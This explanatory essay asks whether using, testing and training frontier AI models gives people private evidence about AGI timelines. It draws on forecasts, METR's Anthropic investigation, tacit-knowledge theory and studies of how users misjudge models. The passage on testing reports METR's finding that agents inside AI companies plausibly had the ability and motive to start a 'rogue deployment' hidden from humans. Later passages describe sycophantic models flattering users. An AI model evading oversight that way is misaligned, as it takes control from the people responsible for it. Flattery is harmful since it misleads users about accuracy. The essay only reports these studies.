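# Hands-on experience with frontier AI models as private evidence about AGI timelines

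## What hands-on experience with frontier models consists of, and what makes it private

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A forecaster's AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date it will arrive. Most published arguments about timelines rely on material that anyone can read, such as benchmark scores and records of spending on computing power. But many people who train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, or use them every day say that the experience itself changed their timelines. Often they cannot say what in the experience did it. Such an overall judgment, or impression, is private evidence, meaning that one party to a disagreement has it and the other lacks it.

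Suppose two software engineers have read the same benchmark results. One also spends her whole working day directing AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. She expects AGI by 2029, and the other expects it around 2040. When he asks what she knows that he doesn't, she offers a few anecdotes that he finds unremarkable.

In real exchanges, the person who appeals to experience is not always the one with the earlier date. In late 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that by 2030 AI would at least match the best human experts in every field, a forecast quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. A reader named Jim asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day. Jim, who gave no date of his own, said he had such a job and saw nothing of the kind there. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel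 (2026) answered that he too uses the models daily. He agreed that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot edit his videos. He bases his date on an argument about AI research. Because progress in that field is easy to measure, he expects AI to improve fastest there and the gains to then spread to other work.

Published timelines differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five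 times as much as a person.

Hands-on experience can explain only some of that gap. Part of it comes from differing definitions. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter author Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists half a dozen different events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines. Another part comes from differing theories. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median for full automation, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil attributes the difference to how strongly each believes in a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research on a fixed stock of computing power. Erdil, the one who works at a frontier developer, gives the later date.

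### Using, testing and training

Daily use shows a person how a model handles work that nobody selected for it, such as half-specified requests, old code, and a client's unstated preferences. The user learns how much correction the model needs, which errors recur, and what changes when a new model replaces the old one. In *Joy & Curiosity #105*, Ball describes a wide gap in opinion between light and heavy users. Some people who have put fewer than a hundred thousand tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) through the latest models conclude that agents cannot write code, while others who have put through billions in a week say that agents now write software better than humans do. Ball works at Amp, a company that makes a coding agent, so he has a commercial reason to side with the second group.

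His account also shows that what users see depends on how they work with a model as well as on the model itself. The changes that impressed him most this year were in working practice. He began asking agents for "irrefutable proof" that their work was sound, and Amp let its agent ship code to production, watch the rollout and read the logs. He contrasts this with people whose employers allow them $50 a week of credit on a cheaper model and who doubt that agents change anything. Two users can honestly report opposite things because they have watched different systems doing different jobs.

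Testers choose the tasks, define success in advance and repeat the runs. This lets them measure failure rates, compare models and set up situations that ordinary work would seldom produce. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI this way. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. An ordinary user is unlikely to learn that from a day's work. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that evaluators favour tasks whose success a machine can judge, which selects for clearly defined problems and leaves out much of the complexity of real work.

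People who train models see progress before there is a product to use. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, they track its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text kept out of the training data. Patel calls this number the very basis of pretraining progress. In *AI #196*, thezvi notes that OpenAI recently published how its models' perplexity, which is computed from the loss, had improved over time. Until a company releases such a curve, outsiders have to guess at it. Trainers also learn which changes produced an improvement, how much computing power it took, and which attempts failed.

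An 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed how much this can alter a forecast when its results were published in November 2026. METR's staff saw pretraining metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's results, and they interviewed about 15 employees. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone with only Anthropic's public models to go on could argue that the pace of improvement had not changed, apart from one jump at the model called Mythos. With the internal models included, METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three of those models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own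 development?*, so Anthropic's researchers could see a longer trend than the public could.

Outsiders can also train models on a small scale. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did. Patel puts the computing cost between tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps $100,000. An experiment of that size teaches outsiders something about what drives improvement, but it doesn't let them see the next frontier model.

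### What stops people from sharing the evidence

Some of what people learn from using models is tacit knowledge, which shows in their judgment but which they can't fully put into words. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) probably shows a trace of it. The update gives four reasons for expecting an "Automated Coder", meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers, sooner than previously forecast. Three of the reasons refer to things a reader can look up: a new version of METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, results for newly evaluated models, and a faster estimated doubling time for that measure. The fourth concerns how long a task, in human working time, a model must be able to complete with 80% reliability to qualify as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of that length from three years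 to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model. He may have had grounds he could have spelled out, but the published list gives no other reason for the change.

Other evidence stays private because it consists of many small events, and reporting them all would take too much time and attention. An engineer who works with agents for months sees thousands of these events: an agent found a bug that she had missed, or misread an instruction it had followed the day before. She could describe any one of them, but a single event would persuade nobody. Ball writes that he has so many moments of disbelief that he constantly wants to post about them in his company's chat, but holds back because he posted the same thing yesterday. Such observations can become public evidence if someone logs the sessions and counts the events in a sample, and the totals may surprise the people who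 made the observations. OpenAI and Google have released data on how their own staff use AI, and Naam reads the figures as evidence that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the popular charts project.

Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. Employees sign non-disclosure agreements, and companies use models internally that they have not released to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes an interview in which Patel told the economist Tyler Cowen about an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. The employee said he had inside information, but when Patel asked whether it was a new model or an evaluation, he answered, "I can't talk about it." Readers get the anecdote third-hand and without the employee's name, as is typical of such evidence.

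METR's investigation is the best-documented case. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. One sceptic, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), said the public version "is missing too much".

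Even so, Anthropic did show the material to METR, which reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers who had seen a private version of the company's report agreed that catastrophic risk from its models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

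Only tacit evidence is unshareable in principle. A user with enough time could recount the small observations, and an employee with permission could disclose the secret, but neither time nor permission would help Kokotajlo write down what he cannot put into words. Another person can sometimes form a similar impression by using the same model in the same way. Ball makes a similar point about Amp's full switch to remote development: "You have to try it to believe it". Outsiders cannot do this with an unreleased model. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR, in informal polls and interviews, that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Outsiders cannot read a full account of what that figure is based on or try the model themselves.

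### Evidence, likelihood ratios and testimony

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio states how much more probable. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a short form if one works with odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its opposite (a 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3):

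odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose the claim is that AGI will arrive by 2030, and the evidence is that a new model has astonished an experienced engineer. Her astonishment supports the claim only to the extent that it is more likely if AGI is that close than if it is not. If each new frontier model would astonish engineers either way, the ratio is near 1, however vivid the experience. If she has used every major release for years and only this one struck her as different in kind, the ratio may be well above 1.

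Her colleague has only her testimony, that is, her report treated as evidence for what she reports. For him, the relevant ratio is the probability that she would say this if AGI were near, divided by the probability that she would say it if AGI were not near. That ratio depends on everything that shapes what people say, including her employer's interests, the mood of her office, and the fact that unimpressed users may not bother to speak. Her report will therefore usually change his view less than the experience changed hers, even if neither of them makes a mistake.

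The reactions to METR's investigation show that listeners give insiders' testimony very different weights. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the 2027 estimate, moved his median for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues name METR's findings as their largest single source of evidence. thezvi made only minor changes. He argued that people at the AI companies had been saying for months that their inside information pointed to short timelines, and asked why anyone had expected investigators with the same information to conclude something else. In terms of the rule, he had already updated his odds on the insiders' testimony, so he roughly expected a report that agreed with them, and its ratio was close to 1. Lifland had presumably discounted the testimony more heavily, so an outside group's measurements gave him much new information.

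### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about hands-on experience tend to mix up whether someone is justified in relying on their own impression, whether the impression is accurate, and what others should conclude from hearing about it. These questions can have different answers in the same case.

Someone who tries a coding agent for an afternoon, on whatever model their employer pays for, might conclude that agents cannot write software. That is a sensible conclusion from the only evidence they have, but if Ball is right about the latest models, it is wrong about those models. The Anthropic employee with the nine-month forecast, by contrast, may have good grounds for his view and may turn out to be right. Patel still could not tell him apart from a colleague carried along by enthusiasm, so it would have been reasonable for Patel to adjust his own view only slightly,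 even if the forecast later came true.

An engineer has only her own impressions to consult. A listener who has collected impressions from hundreds of engineers and compared them with later results may know better than she does how far to trust hers.

Jim combined the questions when he asked whether Patel had a real job, which was a way of asking who had the standing to hold an opinion. Patel believed Jim's description of his work but kept his own forecast, because they disagreed about whether an accurate impression of current systems at one workplace shows what AI research will produce by 2030.

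## The case that using and training models teaches what arguments cannot convey

Jim's question to Patel draws on the old idea that practice teaches people things they could not have learned from a description. The programmer David Crawshaw gives a small example in *Eight more months of agents*, an essay excerpted in Conffab's *crawshaw* (2026). He found language models "entirely uninteresting" until he got a model called Mixtral more or less running on expensive hardware. He writes that he saw the point of the technology only once he was running a model himself. Defenders of hands-on experience have to explain how a moment like that could teach someone anything true, and they can draw on some philosophy and a good deal of psychology to do so.

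### Tacit knowledge

The British-Hungarian philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its best-known form. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he pointed out that he could say he knew how to ride a bicycle or swim, but could not say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Monoskop's *Michael Polanyi*). According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he also thought that an investigator's informed guesses and hunches may aim at the truth even when nobody could state them as propositions.

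Polanyi also explained why skills are hard to put into words. People using a skill rely on many details while focusing on something else, which gives those details their meaning. They can describe what they focus on but may be unable to describe the details they rely on. If they turn their whole attention to one of those details, it loses its meaning.

An engineer reviewing an agent's work might focus on whether the work is sound while relying on the wording of the agent's plan, the order in which it opens files and what it does after a failed test. When a colleague asks for her reasons, she picks out one of these signs, which sounds trivial by itself. People with no skill also struggle to say where their judgments come from, so if she can offer only a few unremarkable anecdotes, that doesn't show whether she has learned anything.

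### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked which professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed. Klein had studied people whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders, who usually think of one course of action, imagine carrying it out, and act on it if it seems sound. The two men expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information the expert has stored in memory. They cite an estimate that chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

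If that is what intuition is, it can be skilled only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning features that someone could in principle identify and that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Both conditions can hold even if the person cannot name any of the cues.

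Firefighting comes fairly close, since a burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses and commanders attend many fires. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Stockbrokers work without valid cues, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Long-range political forecasting looks just as hopeless, because the experts in Philip Tetlock's long study did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Some professions appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein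 call this fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule.

They also concluded that people can't tell by introspection whether an intuition is skilled, since skilled and unskilled intuitions can feel equally certain. Judging an intuition requires looking at the environment and the person's history of learning that environment.

One of their cases shows that skilled questioning can draw out knowledge that people cannot at first put into words. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular incidents and drew out a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. One of the researchers and a new colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses from a different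 hospital and used them to build a training programme. When experience seems impossible to convey, the reason may often be that nobody has yet done this kind of work. A similar interviewer might get from a forecaster like Kokotajlo what he could not write down alone.

### How a heavy user learns

A user of frontier models can meet the first condition only if the models behave regularly enough for her to learn their patterns. They may not, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. In One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick describes a small test of this. He pitched several models a dubious company that would deliver guacamole by drone, and asked each one ten times to rate the idea from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models, with Grok rating the idea higher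 than GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 did. One business pitch is weak evidence, but it suggests that models have stable tendencies despite the random variation. Mollick comes close to Polanyi's point when he writes that people who work with enough models begin to see differences "in ways that are hard to describe, but are easily recognizable".

Experience with human colleagues is a poor substitute for experience with models. Mollick and his co-authors use the phrase "jagged frontier" to describe how AI does well at some tasks that people expect it to fail, and badly at others that look easy. Mollick's host in a Sana Labs interview mentioned models that were good enough for gold at mathematics Olympiads when ChatGPT had only just managed to count the Rs in "strawberry". In *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, Willison (2025) says he would immediately lose trust in a human collaborator who made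 up a code library, but he thinks it a mistake to write off a model for the same error. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The neonatal nurses had to learn something similar, because a few of the signs of infection in newborns are the opposite of those in adults.

The case for heavy users looks strongest on the second condition, quick and clear feedback. Simon Willison, a software developer, recorded in detail a session in which an agent built a web page listing the history of his small software tools. It took just over 17 minutes and cost 61 cents. The first script cut off web addresses, which he saw as soon as he looked at the output. He also saw that a later version of the page lumped separate entries together. By then he had built 83 such tools by prompting models, and he was adding several prototypes a week. In an interview in Lenny's Newsletter,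 he says that code is easier for agents than almost anything else because "either it works or it doesn't work". Willison gets several results in a morning, while a political forecaster may wait ten years for one.

The learning also doesn't need to take very long. In March 2024 Mollick estimated, in a remark that Willison reproduced, that knowing how the models "tick" takes 10 hours of practice. He thought fewer than 5% of the people in his audiences, who included executives and scientists, had practiced that long. Chess masters need about 10,000 hours, though Kahneman and Klein add that most skills take less.

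Users can also learn from new releases by predicting whether a model will manage a task that earlier ones failed, and testing the prediction the same day. Willison advises people to keep a note of tasks a model failed and to try them on its successors. He thinks the sign of a strong new model is that it produces usable results where earlier ones could not. He also asks every model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and Mollick asks every image and video model for an otter on a plane.

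The feedback has flaws, as Willison's own account shows. He asked the agent to set up automatic publishing for his page, and the page appeared. But he noticed two publishing jobs running where he had expected one. The old process was still active, and the new version stayed up only because it happened to finish last. Someone with less experience of software would have thought the setup had worked properly. How much users learn from a model's output depends on how well they can judge it, so a novice may get fast feedback that is wrong.

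Users can also produce the evidence that confirms their own beliefs. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had frequent intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected the patients he had picked out. A milder version of this could happen to a sceptic who gives an agent only trivial jobs and so never sees it do anything that would change her mind.

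### What breadth adds

AGI implies general ability, but benchmarks usually measure something narrower. Mollick complains that the few robust benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, leaving very little to guide people who care about writing, sociological analysis, business advice or empathy. Even a popular test of general knowledge can be hard to interpret. He cites one that includes a question about the title of a 1979 live album by the band Cheap Trick, and says he has no idea what a correct answer shows. Both complaints fit Naam's point that evaluators favour tasks a machine can score.

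A heavy user's tasks are not designed for automatic scoring. *Among the Agents* (2026), published by the policy think tank FAI, lists what one person did with agents in a month, including automating invoices, simulating hydrological systems, gathering and analysing proposed state laws on AI, and building a model to predict American corn yields. Someone who has watched the same system handle all of these has seen generality that she would otherwise have to infer from a few scores. If she then finds a model failing at fewer and fewer of her unrelated tasks, she has a reason to think that its ability is general, though she could not easily express that reason as a number.

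This is a good argument for people whose work is varied, but it is weaker for a programmer who uses agents only to program. For its GDPval benchmark, OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to supply realistic projects from many industries. Other experts then graded the results without knowing which came from AI. The best models of 2025 beat human experts in areas such as software development and personal financial advice, but lost easily to pharmacists, industrial engineers and estate agents. A programmer who used those models only for her own work would have seen mostly their strengths.

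GDPval also shows that careful testers can measure messy work if they are willing to spend the time, since each question took more than an hour to grade. Users also get slower feedback as their work gets more varied. The FAI list says that the corn model "appears" to be very accurate but that the proof is still to come, and that the automated analysis of bills is no substitute for reading them.

None of this favours early dates for AGI in particular. Over two years of what he called great results, Willison learned a great deal about what models could do for a programmer. In March 2025 he still told his readers to ignore the "AGI" hype and described LLMs as "fancy autocomplete".

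### What training adds

People who train models have a separate argument, which concerns progress more than present ability. Before a large training run, a developer will typically train smaller versions, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict the large model's loss. When the run finishes, the team learns how good the prediction was. Staff can also test versions of the model saved during the run and watch an ability appear and improve.

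People who train models also see failures. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, notes that a developer needs computing power for many failed runs and preliminary experiments as well as the final run. A team that has traced a bad run to a fault, fixed it and watched the loss fall again will tend to treat the next setback as fixable. Outsiders see only that no new model has come out. Aschenbrenner writes that a year after GPT-4's release, some of them were announcing that AI had stagnated, while the next generation of models was still in preparation.

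*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the best-known case of this kind. It opens, "You can see the future first in San Francisco." Aschenbrenner estimated that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in that city and in the AI companies, understood what was coming. He admired those who had "trusted the trendlines" when others thought them crazy, and readers could check those trendlines themselves because they were public.

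His calculation counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a factor of three, and that better algorithms add about the same again. Together these raise "effective compute" about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years, though he projected about 100,000-fold for the four years to the end of 2027. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for giving models tools and removing other obvious handicaps. Since the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had followed a similar increase, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher.

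Results on one mathematics test show why trust in such curves grew. When researchers released the MATH benchmark in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of its problems, and professional forecasters expected modest progress. By mid-2022 the best model solved 50%, and by the time of the essay the leading models solved more than 90%. People who had expected scale to keep working saw clear evidence for their view more than once.

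Hands-on knowledge appears in the last chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*. Aschenbrenner writes that he had long taken these ideas seriously in the abstract, as models and probability estimates, and that "Now it feels extremely visceral." He says he can basically name the computing cluster that will train AGI, the rough combination of algorithms, the unsolved problems and the people who will matter. Some of that is real information, since a person who knows which problems remain and how colleagues plan to attack them is better placed to forecast AGI than someone who knows only that a curve has gone up. If Kahneman and Klein are right about confidence, the visceral feeling adds no further information. The essay's main argument depends on neither the inside knowledge nor the feeling, because anyone could check the arithmetic.

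Ronak Malde, who trained the coding model SWE-1 at the software company Windsurf and then founded Trajectory, gives a more recent account. In a talk that the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, he describes a cycle in which developers build a benchmark, train models against it, and replace it once scores approach the maximum. Each cycle used to take years and now takes months. The remaining tasks are long and expensive, some lasting days. Someone who has been through several cycles has seen models overcome a series of obstacles that had seemed lasting, and may reasonably expect them to overcome the next.

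The best support for the trainers' claim to extra knowledge is METR's finding at Anthropic that unreleased models showed a faster trend than the one outsiders could see. Anthropic has also said that some of its own judgment is hard to convey to others. That claim fits Polanyi's account, but outsiders cannot check it.

By Kahneman and Klein's standard, training models teaches some things much better than others. Small experiments can give results in hours or days, so a researcher may run hundreds and become skilled at guessing which changes will help. But full-scale frontier runs are rare. A researcher's hunch about the next run is therefore better supported than one about what models will do several generations later.

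### Whether the lessons go stale

Shanteau found that people develop expertise more easily when the thing they study stays the same. Livestock judges can count on cows being much as they were last year, but frontier models change every few months. Critics can therefore object that by the time a user has learned a model's habits, the company has replaced it. Crawshaw concedes that the limits of agents "keep moving right now, which means constant re-learning". In AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (2026), Ash Prabaker and Andrew Wilson say that as models improve, engineers also have to change the harness, the software around a model that keeps it working and checks its results. Many professionals have fallen behind. Willison recalls that a lot of software engineers "woke up in January and February" to find that a technology they had only half followed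 had become very good.

Defenders can reply that what matters is whether people learn faster than models change. If a new model arrives every two months, a user who gets 30 checkable results a day will have about 1,800 from each model before the next one arrives. Some of what she learned also carries over, because she knows which tests to run first. Mollick says that with a little practice it becomes easy to get the feel of a new model.

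Outdated evidence also misleads the people she is arguing with more than it misleads her. Crawshaw warns that people who economise by using a cheap or second-rate model "learn the wrong lessons". Someone who tried an agent once, a year ago, has no later experience to correct that impression. Published arguments also go out of date, and their authors may not revise them.

The most interesting reply is that users can also learn how models change. Someone who keeps a file of tasks that models have failed knows roughly how many of them each release has solved, and whether the pace is increasing. That bears on timelines more directly than any single model's habits do, but it is also where she has the least evidence. Good tests eventually become too easy. Mollick, for example, moved on from an otter on a plane to fake documentary footage of a 1960s band and a swarm of otters, so his newer results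 can't be measured on the same scale as the old ones. And while she may have thousands of observations of each model, a person who has used every major release since GPT-4 in 2023 has seen perhaps a few dozen changes of model, and has had no feedback on when AGI will arrive.

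## The case that hands-on impressions mislead

Someone who has used every major release forms impressions of level, meaning how able the current model is, and of change, meaning how much better it is than the model before. A timeline depends on both, since a forecaster needs some idea of how far AI still has to go and how fast it is moving. But an error can spoil one impression and leave the other intact:

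perceived improvement = real improvement + (error about the new model − error about the old one)

If she overrates every model by the same amount, the bracket is zero, and she is right about how much AI has improved even though she is wrong about its current level. She misjudges progress only when her error changes from one release to the next.

### Judging a model as one would judge a person

It is safe to assume that a stranger who solves a calculus problem can also add, but the same assumption may not hold for a model with uneven abilities.

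Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly. They call the rule behind these judgments the "human generalization function". In their online survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 of these before-and-after examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks.

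Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision. The revisions people did make followed enough of a pattern that BERT, a small language model, could predict them fairly well from the text of the questions. Its predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

The researchers then used BERT's predictions in place of a typical person and compared them with the real answers of eight models. They scored each expectation like this:

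score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α sets how much credit goes to distrusting a wrong answer. A person should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so an α of 1 means a threshold of 50% and an α of 99 means 99%. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best scaled score, 0.569. At 99% it came last with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392. The gap is small, but it suggests that people overestimated the most capable model's reliability more than they did the other models'. In one example, people who saw a Llama-2 model work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do a line of basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

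In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Dreyfuss and Raux explain such mistakes by "human projection", the assumption that whatever people find hard is also hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do better on problems that people find easier, and they lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

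Some people kept making this mistake despite a good deal of feedback. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. The best policy was to use the AI only for the problems that people find hard. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when the researchers gave it a name and made its answers appear as if someone were typing them, compared with 15% when they presented it as a neutral black box.

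Later experiments are mixed. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool drawing diagrams, then let them bid for the chance to use it. Bids averaged 27 cents among people who had seen one error in ten and 21 cents among those who had seen five in ten. But errors on easy diagrams lowered bids only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to predict GPT-4o's choices in economic problems involving things like risk and patience. On average, the predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and participants with more experience of generative AI predicted no better. That experiment was about a model's choices, not its abilities,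 but it gives some reason to doubt that experience stops people from expecting AI to behave like humans.

Heavy users can answer that these participants judged a model on only one, ten or 60 answers. An engineer who works with agents for months sees thousands of results and doesn't need to reason from what a person would do. Vafa and colleagues also expect that people's generalisations may change as they come to understand the models better.

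This is a good answer for the tasks she has practised. But to conclude that AGI is near, she has to generalise again, this time to work she has never given the model. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. A programmer who makes that assumption will too readily conclude that a model is nearly general because it is excellent at her work.

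Projection mainly distorts people's judgments of how capable a model is. They rate it too high or too low, depending on which answers they happen to see. Projection can also distort their judgments of how much models have improved if a new release fixes a failing that would be embarrassing in a person. For example, a model that can now count the Rs in "strawberry" may seem to have improved more than it has.

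### Style and flattery

A well-presented answer can also make a model look more capable than it is. Some evidence for this comes from arenas, websites where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o-mini did so well in its arena and Claude so badly, when anecdotal experience suggested otherwise. Adjusting for the length and formatting of answers changed the ranking.

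Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, extended this kind of analysis beyond length and formatting, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They used a standard model of paired contests with terms added for presentation:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f × Δ_f)

Each β measures how strongly voters prefer a model after adjusting for presentation. Each Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the amount of bold text, and γ_f is that feature's association with winning. The function σ turns the total into a probability. An answer had 11% higher odds of winning when it had one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, and 16.8% higher odds when its vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied. Adjusting for every feature moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, including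 gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places.

These associations don't prove that presentation misled anyone. A longer answer may be more complete, and a writer who chooses words well may also think well. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with outside benchmarks, they couldn't show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better than the raw one. Arena concedes a similar weakness in its adjustment for positive tone, since positive answers may be better.

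Experiments on sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users and flatter them, give firmer evidence because the researchers control how the model behaves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality. They also had more confidence in the model's capability and reliability, which could affect someone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

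Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested how well each version stuck to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the default version with no special instructions scored 59.6%, and the version told to put agreement first scored 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then used one of these versions, or a mildly flattering one, to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. They found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, and trusted it less than the default. But they rated the flattering versions no higher than the default.

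Flattery may also backfire past a certain point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about 1,000 people a range of replies, from critical to glorifying, to someone describing a conflict. As the replies became warmer, trust and perceived competence rose and then fell.

In most of these conversations, people had no quick way to check whether the model was right. An engineer can check by running the code, so flattery should mislead her less than it misleads someone asking for advice.

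In *A Bear Case*, an essay from early 2025, Thane Ruthenis argues that developers can easily game "vibe checks", informal tests of how clever a new model feels, by giving the model a better personality. For example, people reported that GPT-4o "feels much smarter" after an upgrade, but Ruthenis thought that OpenAI had merely improved its personality.

He also thinks users supply much of the intelligence they see in a model. He calls this "eisegesis", a word for reading one's own ideas into a text. While brainstorming, a user might pick the sensible interpretation of a vague answer, choose the promising direction, and credit the model with the result.

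Ruthenis gives no measurements to show that GPT-4o hadn't become more capable, so his main example is a guess. He also says he was impressed by Deep Research, an AI tool that writes research summaries, until he learned to spot its poor work. That supports his point about first impressions, but further hands-on experience corrected him. His broader forecast, that later models would bring only subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps", fits badly with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up, though he doubts that benchmarks measure what people think they do.

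If every model flatters its users equally, users will misjudge how capable the models are but not how much they improve. A change of personality between versions distorts both judgments. Users may see progress where there is none. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that some users will also mistake an improvement for a decline if a developer makes its next model more accurate and less agreeable.

### Choosing the tasks

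Users decide what to give a model, so the success rate they see depends partly on their own choices. Suppose a model completes 90% of routine coding tasks and 30% of design tasks. An engineer who gives it equal numbers of each will see it succeed 60% of the time. After a few weeks she learns what it is good at and gives it nine routine tasks for every design task. The same model now succeeds 84% of the time. If a new version arrived during those weeks, she might credit it with an improvement that came from what she had learned.

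*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) presents a theory of how users learn where a model is reliable. Users can't see this at first, and how much they gain from the model depends on whether they find the areas where it is reliable. A skilled user's high success rate is therefore partly due to her knowledge of where to use the model.

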